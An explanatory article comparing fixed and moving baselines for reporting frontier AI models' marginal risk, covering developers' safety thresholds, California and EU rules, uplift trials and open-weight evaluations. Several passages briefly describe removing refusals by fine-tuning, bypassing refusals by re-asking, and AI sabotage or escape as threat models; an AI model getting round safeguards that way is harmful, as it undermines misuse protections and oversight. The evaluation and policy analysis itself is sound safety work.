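# Relative and absolute baselines for reporting an AI model's risk

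## What is marginal risk, and what can it be measured against?

In AI governance, marginal risk is the difference between the risk in a world that contains a new AI model and the risk in a baseline world that an assessor picks for comparison. The baseline can be real, such as the world on the day before the release, or imagined, such as a world in which nobody ever built a large language model. Developers of the most capable models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, observes that these developers increasingly focus on marginal risk when they assess their models.

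A developer could instead report the total risk. A model may add almost nothing to a danger that is already too great, so its marginal risk can be reassuring when the total risk is not. Williams and colleagues explain why comparing risks is still attractive. Catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances, and have left little data, so nobody can reliably estimate the total. A comparison between two situations may still be meaningful when both probabilities are uncertain.

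### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a large assessment of AI safety research, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Under that definition, a late product launch is also a risk. They prefer the narrower definition in the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns the probability and severity of harm to people.

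Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen prompts and answers with classifiers (programs that label text as harmless or suspect), limit who gets access, and protect the weights (the numerical parameters needed to run the model independently). A model's absolute risk is the risk of harm through that model with its safeguards in place, whether or not another model could have been used instead.

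For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, risk "after its safeguards" has to include the risk that someone removes them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, notes that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. It concludes that an assessor should look at what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, rather than at how the model behaves at release.

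Aggregate risk is the risk from all AI systems together. Terminology varies between sources, so a reader has to check how each one uses its terms. Williams and colleagues, for example, use "absolute risk" for the total amount of risk, not for one model's share of it.

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task when a model is added to the tools they already have. An uplift study measures it by comparing participants who are given the model with a group that has, for example, only the Internet. Uplift is evidence about marginal risk, but it is a different quantity. A model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure adds to the risk of an attack only if novices attempt one, that procedure was among the things stopping them, and the rest of the plan works. It also matters whose performance the study measures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber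 Threats* (2026) criticises developers for thresholds that often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, and warns that tests may underestimate the risk if they don't sufficiently consider experts.

Developers publish these judgements in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. It usually commits the developer to applying a given safeguard if tests find that a model has a given capability. Such policies first appeared in late 2023, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A system card describes a single model's capabilities and safety tests, and is published alongside that model. A risk report appears periodically and assesses the risk from all of a developer's models together. A system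 card therefore lends itself to assessing how much risk one model adds, while a risk report makes it easier to assess how large the total risk has become.

### The debate on open models

The idea entered AI policy through a dispute about open models. In 2023 an American executive order told the Department of Commerce to report on their benefits and risks. Critics pointed out that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already on the Internet. Both remarks were true, and neither settles how much danger the models add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for answering that question, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

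1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and the resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

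Step 2 requires the analyst to describe the existing risk, so a complete analysis gives a level of risk as well as an increment. Few analyses at the time were complete. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from spear-phishing to biosecurity, against the six steps and found gaps in six of the studies. They noted that the studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not on their own demonstrate an increased risk from open models.

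They also applied the framework to two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated search for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers had long had tools for it and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable. Photoshop had existed for decades, but an open image model tuned to a particular person let people with no skill produce such images, and workable defences seemed hard to find. Both judgments were about the models of early 2024, and for vulnerabilities they explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

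Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a rule for deciding whether to release a model. It contains no procedure for weighing benefits against risks, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

### The baselines in use

Assessors mainly compare a new model with an unaided person, a person with a search engine, the technology available in a fixed year, the developer's previous model, the best model available, or a competitor's model.

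When the baseline is a person, assessors compare performance on a specific task. They may compare the model with a human doing the same task alone, which indicates whether the model could replace expertise, or compare a human who has the model with one who doesn't, which measures uplift. Both results depend on who the humans are. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that such comparisons mean little unless researchers choose and describe their human participants far more carefully. Giving the baseline person a search engine makes the model less likely to appear dangerous, because some of what it can tell a would-be attacker can be found with a few searches. A comparison with someone who has no tools would attribute all of that information to the model.

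The other baselines describe the state of technology. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide them into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and it stays fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it changes with every release that makes harm easier. The label "pre-AI" is a little loose, because Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example of a world without modern AI, whereas Williams and colleagues describe a baseline in which people have the models that were available in 2023. An assessor who writes only "2023" leaves it unclear which is meant.

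Using a fixed year as the baseline keeps comparisons consistent. The Frontier Model Forum objects that it may disadvantage a careful developer whose rivals do not use the same baseline, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. If a laboratory technique becomes cheap between 2023 and 2026, a comparison with 2023 attributes the resulting increase in risk to the model unless the assessor corrects for it.

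The developer's own previous model is a suitable baseline for routine updates, because the assessor has full access to both versions and can run identical tests on them. This comparison shows whether the update increased risk, but not whether the old version was safe. If the baseline is the best model available, the assessor asks whether the new model enables anything that a determined person could not already do with AI. Tse and colleagues base their advice on this second comparison. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open-weight release that exceeds the best closed models, standardised tests for one at the same level, and lighter measures for one well below it. They add that small increases can compound over successive releases.

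A competitor baseline is a post-AI baseline set by another developer's model and its safeguards. The safeguards matter as much as the capabilities. A rival's model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to hardly raises the baseline, because it gives an attacker little help. The baseline does rise if attackers can easily get around the refusals.

Other baselines are possible. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the process that an AI system is about to replace as its baseline, because an organisation often has no record of correct answers against which to score either the process or the system. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, such as a restricted release of the same model. The difference from that baseline measures the risk of a decision about access rather than the risk of building the model.

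Readers cannot tell from the phrase "marginal risk" alone which of these baselines an assessor has chosen. Alaga and Chen apply it to both fixed and moving baselines. The Frontier Model Forum uses it only for moving baselines and contrasts it with "static historical standards". Bengio and colleagues define it as an increase in risk "beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies", which amounts to a post-AI baseline. Two developers who both report a low marginal risk may therefore have measured it against quite different baselines.

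### One model, several true figures

In an invented example, there is one kind of disaster and it is always equally severe, so only its probability varies. Its yearly probability is 0.10% without modern AI and 0.29% with the models already available. When a developer releases a new model, the probability rises to 0.37%. Over 10,000 years at each probability, one would expect 10, 29 and 37 disasters respectively. The new model can do everything the older ones can, and somebody uses it in 20 of the 37 disasters.

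| Statement about the new model | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk against the post-AI baseline | 0.37 − 0.29 | 0.08 percentage points |
| Marginal risk against the pre-AI baseline | 0.37 − 0.10 | 0.27 percentage points |
| Absolute risk | 20 in 10,000 | 0.20% |
| Part of the absolute risk that would have occurred anyway | 0.20 − 0.08 | 0.12 percentage points |

In the last line, 17 of the 37 disasters do not involve the new model and would have happened without it. There were 29 disasters before the release. The other 12 of these still happen, but the perpetrators have switched to the new model. Nobody would have managed the remaining 8 before the release, so the new model is involved in 20 disasters, the 12 and the 8 together.

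This assumes that the release prevents none of the original 29. A model that helped defenders more than attackers could have a negative marginal risk, but its absolute risk would stay above zero as long as anyone used it to do harm.

The new model adds 0.27 points against the pre-AI baseline, although it plays a part in only 0.20% worth of disasters, because that baseline excludes the older models too. The new model can do everything the older ones can, so it could produce the full 0.37% if it were the only model and were as easy to get as they are. In the actual world, some people still use the older models. If the new model lacked some of their abilities, the 0.27 points would describe what all the models add together, and the developer could not attribute the whole figure to the new one.

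People often call comparisons like these "relative", but none of these figures is a ratio. The word has two easily confused meanings. It can mean that a risk is compared with an alternative, as every marginal risk is, or that one probability is divided by another, as in the medical term "relative risk". Williams and colleagues write "relative risk" in a footnote where they mean marginal risk.

In the example, the release multiplies the probability of disaster by about 1.28 against the post-AI baseline (0.37% divided by 0.29%) and by 3.7 against the pre-AI baseline. A ratio alone doesn't show the size of the increase. A rise from 29% to 37% would have the same ratio of 1.28 but would mean a hundred times as many additional disasters. Reporting only the difference leaves out the starting risk, since 0.08 percentage points could be added to almost nothing or to a risk that no government would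 tolerate.

So the developer of this model could truthfully describe its risk in four ways in the system card. It could write that the release raises the yearly probability of disaster by 0.08 percentage points, or that the release raises it by 28%. It could also write that the model adds 0.27 percentage points compared with a world without modern AI, or that the model plays a part in disasters with a yearly probability of 0.20%, most of which would have happened anyway.

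## Which baselines do developers and laws use?

In a safety framework, the baseline matters most in the capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the developer has to add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI developers mostly use such thresholds to decide which risks to accept, whereas established industries have explicit methods for setting a tolerable level of risk. A typical threshold is met when a model gives an attacker "significant" help, so someone has to decide what the attacker could have done without the model.

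*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organisation METR, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The table below covers six of them. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The wording for the other four dates from 2025 and comes from Williams and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

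| Developer | Threshold | Point of comparison | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Fixed |
| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | None stated | Unclear |
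| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Moving |
| Microsoft | Any capability it tracks | Tools and information currently available, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Meta | Catastrophic threat scenarios | The same world without this particular model | Moving |
| Google DeepMind | Helping a poorly resourced actor cause mass casualties | None stated | Unclear |

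### Thresholds tied to a year

OpenAI's biology threshold has the clearest baseline of the six. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the novice in this comparison has search engines and the scientific literature but nothing like a current chatbot. OpenAI also mentions 2021 in its criteria for which kinds of risk to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the actor could not achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example of what "existing" might mean here.

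For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI changes the baseline year to 2024. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of the two tests for the "Critical" level is whether a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for several months running. This baseline is fixed, but it isn't a pre-AI baseline, because researchers in 2024 already had language models to help them.

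In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. It sorts biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers. The first covers models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" and doesn't specify a year, while the second keeps the comparison with 2021. Public information has grown since 2021, so a model could in principle fit both tiers if it had little advantage over what is public now but still gave a novice meaningful help by the standard of 2021.

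OpenAI still uses the older framework, though perhaps not for long. When it released the legal document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI used the existing threshold to judge, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached that level.

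That threshold has no baseline. A model meets it if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, whatever other models can do. Under a threshold worded like this, the tenth model with that ability gets the same verdict as the first.

Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, but puts it in a footnote. A model meets its threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. The task must be one that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this baseline includes an AI assistant that OpenAI's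 hypothetical novice of 2021 lacks.

The policy's threshold for non-novel weapons concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but it no longer specifies what to compare that help against. The Frontier Model Forum records that in May 2025 Anthropic judged the corresponding capability by comparing attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023. Both groups were to have funding and up to a year. The omission may make little practical difference for now, because Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving the safeguards for this threshold. However, it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether another developer's model would meet the threshold.

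In the same table, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" through their products. This claim is about marginal risk, and it also lacks a baseline. If the baseline is a world without the product, a developer could meet the standard just because a rival already sells something equally dangerous. A 2023 baseline would be much harder to meet.

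For automated research, Anthropic uses a rate of progress as its baseline. One way to cross the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause. The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without such contributions. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of training normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, the threshold is a factor of about 81 (9 × 9). OpenAI's 2024 baseline is easier to look up, but it includes any acceleration AI had already caused by then. Anthropic's baseline excludes that acceleration, but it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI.

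### Thresholds tied to what exists now

Amazon's thresholds concern material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". This baseline changes as new tools become available. Williams and colleagues point out that these tools may or may not include other AI models. If they don't, Amazon compares its model with search engines and published papers, which is fairly close to OpenAI's comparison. If they do, Amazon's model must exceed the best AI on the market to cross the threshold.

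Microsoft removes part of this ambiguity by naming open-weight models among the tools an attacker already has. This is reasonable, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But it also allows a single open release by another company to add to the baseline a capability that Microsoft would have treated as new.

Meta's test is the hardest for a model to meet, and so the most permissive for the developer. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model is critical only if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Suppose two companies have equally capable models, either of which would be enough for an attack. Read literally, the definition makes neither model critical, because the attack could go ahead with the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test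 in practice, so Meta may not read it this literally.

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for biology was a "substantial increase" in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. It did not specify the baseline for measuring that increase. According to Williams and colleagues, the company's September 2025 framework allowed it to adjust how strictly it protects a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities.

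Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews the policies. Its main finding is that developers are inconsistent in specifying whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, and it recommends that each developer make this clear. Anthropic's footnote and OpenAI's year do so only partly, because both companies leave other thresholds in the same documents without a stated baseline. Knowing that a developer "uses 2023" or "uses 2021" is therefore not enough to interpret everything it reports.

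### One threshold, two verdicts

OpenAI's biology threshold is a convenient test case because its baseline is in brackets and easy to replace. In an invented example, 100 novices attempt the steps needed to create a known biological threat, under safe conditions and with harmless materials. Five succeed with the tools of 2021. Thirty succeed with everything available the day before the new model's release, including older AI models, and 34 succeed when they also have the new model. The developer decided beforehand that 10 additional successes count as "meaningful".

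Compared with the tools of 2021, the model adds 29 successes (34 − 5), which is well over the threshold, so the developer has to build strong safeguards before release. If the bracket read "tools available today", the model would add 4 (34 − 30) and fall below the threshold. The model and the novices are the same in both cases, and "meaningful counterfactual assistance" fits both comparisons equally well.

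The fixed year is an awkward baseline for a weaker model. Suppose such a model lets 25 novices succeed when their only other tools are those of 2021. That is 20 more than in 2021, so this model also crosses the threshold. But novices who already have today's tools gain nothing from it, and 30 succeed with or without it. Its developer must therefore pay for safeguards that protect nobody, at least as long as attackers know about the better models and can get them.

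The required increase of 10 successes was also a choice. If it had been 3, the first model would have crossed the threshold under both baselines. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every developer's biology threshold contains a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that none of these words has an agreed size. Two developers can therefore use the same wording and the same baseline and still disagree about the same result.

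### The case for each approach

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents a choice between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments", its names for fixed and moving baselines. A static standard keeps comparisons consistent and prevents what the Forum elsewhere calls a "shifting goalpost". As freely available tools improve, each new model's advantage over them may stay constant or shrink, even while its capabilities grow to a level that calls for a response from society. Comparing each model with the tools available in a fixed year would still show that growth.

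The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers may be unable to maintain a fixed standard without binding rules for the whole industry. A moving baseline lets a developer focus on safeguards that prevent harm, but small increases in risk may add up even if none of them crosses a threshold. A careless developer can also shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model, including for developers who objected.

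The Forum leaves the choice open, but suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That would stop any one developer from falling behind the others, but it would not fix a baseline that is too low.

The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, because a framework usually contains two decisions. The developer first decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and then whether its safeguards are good enough for release. According to the Forum, Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fixed 2023 baseline for the first decision and took competitors' actions into account in the second. A fixed year suits the first decision well because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed capability may mean that nobody considers safeguards at all.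 The arguments for a moving baseline are stronger in the second decision, where the developer has to ask what a safeguard would achieve. They are also easier to abuse there, since several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

Some risks have no earlier level to compare with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal thresholds where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Without AI, the probability that an AI system sabotages its developer is zero, so the added risk is the whole risk. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI accordingly describes systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, without comparison to a baseline.

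Even for existing dangers, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include a company's own models or only its competitors'. Another question is whether to include models that competitors are expected to release soon. If a company counts those, it may act recklessly partly because it assumes its competitors will, while they reason the same way about it.

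### Laws and official advice

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised policymakers to centre their approach on marginal risk. Experts convened by Governor Newsom published it in June 2025, before the state legislated. As with the developers' thresholds, the strictness of a law based on this advice depends on the baseline.

The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) followed in September 2025. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and defines that risk by the scale of the harm and the model's part in it. The framework OpenAI wrote partly to comply with the act covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in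 damage.

The phrase "materially contribute" is closer to absolute risk than to marginal risk, since a getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if other drivers were available. But the California definition also includes a baseline, because SB 53 as enacted excludes risks from information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).

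Under this exception, a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. The comparison is therefore with the present world without foundation models, a baseline that none of the six developers clearly uses. It changes as more information is published, so a dangerous protocol becomes part of the baseline once a journal publishes it. It doesn't change when another company releases a more dangerous model, which removes one of the main objections to moving baselines. The exception covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself.

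The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to let a developer assess marginal risk relative to open models when securing its own model's weights against theft. Tight security achieves little if anyone can download the weights of an equally capable model for free. They find it less clear whether a developer may also compare itself with competitors when it chooses safeguards against misuse and accidents.

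The Code contains another comparison, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer can skip some of the assessment, such as evaluation by outside experts, if the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant tests and has no known differences likely to increase the risk. The developer must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risk is unacceptable, so a rival's badly protected model would be a poor choice. Unlike Meta's test, which makes a new model look better if an equally dangerous one already exists, the Code's provision helps a developer only if the reference model was safe enough to begin with.

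## How does the choice of baseline change a measured result?

An uplift trial resembles a trial of a new drug. Researchers recruit people to stand in for would-be attackers, divide them at random into two groups and set both groups the same task. One group, the treatment arm, may use the AI model, and the other, the control arm, may not. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and patient, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model. The researchers choose the outcome beforehand, such as the share of participants who finish the task or a score that experts give to a written plan.

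In an uplift study, the control arm is the baseline. Researchers credit the model only with what the treatment arm achieves beyond the control arm, so anything the control arm is allowed to use counts as help that an attacker already has. The baseline is pre-AI if researchers block all chatbots in the control arm, and post-AI if they allow last year's. Switching from the first to the second may remove most of the measured uplift, even though the new model is the same.

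### Two trials with an Internet-only control arm

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions. The five tasks used harmless materials and together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

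Seventy-seven participants could use the Internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the Internet. For this group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five who had only the Internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the Internet-only group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

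This result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the two arms. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end would be a serious concern, while the lower end would mean that the models made success less likely.

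This control arm could use the 2025 web but not its AI tools, which is close to the "tools available in 2021" in OpenAI's biology threshold. The treatment arm could use products from three companies, and GPT-5 was added two weeks before the end. The result therefore describes the combined uplift from that summer's leading models, so none of the three companies could report it as the uplift from its own model.

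Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, so even the Internet-only baseline included a good deal of help.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial that Anthropic ran for the Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic Internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that people with Claude, especially those with Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical errors.

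Both trials compared AI assistance with the Internet alone, so the baseline probably doesn't explain why only one found a clear uplift. A more likely explanation is that they measured different outcomes. Anthropic's graders assessed a text, which a language model can produce directly. Hong and colleagues required living cells and working samples, which also depend on steady hands and on recognising a healthy culture by eye. The planning groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could have shifted the average.

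### Why small increments are hard to test on people

Neither trial shows what a new model adds to the AI that people already have. A researcher could measure this by giving the control arm the existing models, but the trial would have to be enormous. If the success rates in the two arms are *p* and *q*, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

*n* ≈ 8.6 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

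The factor 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard Hong and colleagues chose. With the rates they assumed, 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 72 people per arm, close to the 75 they calculated.

In the invented example used earlier for OpenAI's threshold, 5% of novices succeeded with the tools available in 2021, 30% with everything available today, and 34% when they also had the new model. A researcher needs about 28 people per arm to detect the rise from 5% to 34%, but about 2,300 per arm to detect the rise from 30% to 34%. The second trial would need about 4,600 novices in total, which is impractical for an eight-week laboratory study.

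Small trials are less of a problem for written plans, because a graded score can detect smaller differences than a pass or fail. For laboratory work, a developer can realistically run a human trial to test whether AI helps novices, but almost never one large enough to test whether this year's model helps more than last year's. A trial that reports "no significant uplift" over existing AI may have been too small to detect a difference.

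### Comparing models with models

The usual alternative is to give several models the same test questions, without human participants. This is inexpensive and precise enough to detect small differences in capability. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. For biology, the "High" level has a fixed baseline, while the baseline for comparison with other open models changes as those models improve.

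In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further on biology with a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three competing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

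One of the biology tests consists of free-response questions about creating biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on it because it refused to answer. The comparison below uses its score after the additional training.

| Baseline | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Human experts, who score about 20% | Higher |
| The three open-weight rivals | No clear difference |
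| o3 | Lower |

OpenAI could have used the same score to accurately describe the model as better than an expert, no better than what anyone can already download, or weaker than its own product. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts on another test, which involved finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the comparison with people also depends on the task.

The comparison with o3 was mainly a way to determine whether gpt-oss reached the "High" level. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a model that generally scored lower than o3 was presumably below it too. This reasoning depends on the original judgement about o3 being correct. OpenAI was already treating a stronger system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A comparison with ChatGPT Agent would probably have made gpt-oss look even less significant, but it would not have shown that gpt-oss was below the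 threshold.

For an attacker, the open rivals are a more relevant baseline than o3. Wallace and colleagues tested a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what people might get by tricking the public version. If the public version's safeguards worked, attackers never had that much help, and the comparison with o3 understates how much gpt-oss gave them. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than the open rivals. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

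Wallace and colleagues call this a minimal marginal risk. They had not fine-tuned the rivals in the same way, so they were comparing the worst case for their own model with a milder case for the others. This should exaggerate the gap, which makes their conclusion more credible. But calling the risk "minimal" is a judgement about how many additional attacks correspond to 4 points on a benchmark, and nobody knows that number.

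In the hacking tests, o3 was the only comparison. The hardest exercises were simulated attacks on a network, and every model scored zero on them unless it received hints. The difference between gpt-oss and o3 was therefore zero, but it would also have been zero if both had completed every attack. A small difference is much more reassuring when both models fail. Wallace and colleagues advise developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small advances could eventually reach a dangerous level.

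### How fast the moving baseline moves

By mid-2026, open-weight models no longer failed such tests completely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

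On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On a 32-step simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Suppose Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 by its advantage over the best open-weight model on the short tasks. That advantage would have been considerable in February and roughly zero by June, even though Opus 4.6 had not changed. A statement about marginal risk against a post-AI baseline therefore needs a date, and it may no longer be accurate after half a year. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after their trial ended, so even the results of a well-run trial with a post-AI control arm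 could be out of date when they are published.

AISI's estimate covers only hacking, although its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the general gap at a similar four to eight months. AISI didn't try to get the most out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. AISI also doesn't claim that open models will match the unusually large advances of two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, on the same schedule, and the gap could widen again.

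Models with equal scores can still differ in ways that matter to an attacker. The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.5. On tasks that both solved every time, AISI calculates a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times cheaper. Judged by scores alone, DeepSeek V4-Pro would add no marginal risk, but its lower cost would matter a lot to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets. DeepSeek V4-Pro also refused only occasionally, and AISI could get past those refusals by asking again.

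Government testers also compared another 2026 release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with two baselines. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model on 41 vulnerabilities from the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 performed far worse than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, which made its result the best yet for an open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

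Kimi K3 added nothing to the most advanced capabilities in existence, but it did add to what people could use without a company monitoring them. The choice between these two measures of its marginal risk depends mostly on whether attackers can get around the American companies' safeguards, since Kimi K3 changes little if they can.

### Ratios and differences

An assessor who has chosen a baseline can report the result as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who succeed at a task by 5 percentage points. If 1% of the control arm succeeds, the treatment arm reaches 6%, a sixfold uplift. If 20% of the control arm succeeds, the treatment arm reaches 25%, a 1.25-fold uplift. In both cases, 1,000 novices with the model produce 50 more successes than 1,000 without it.

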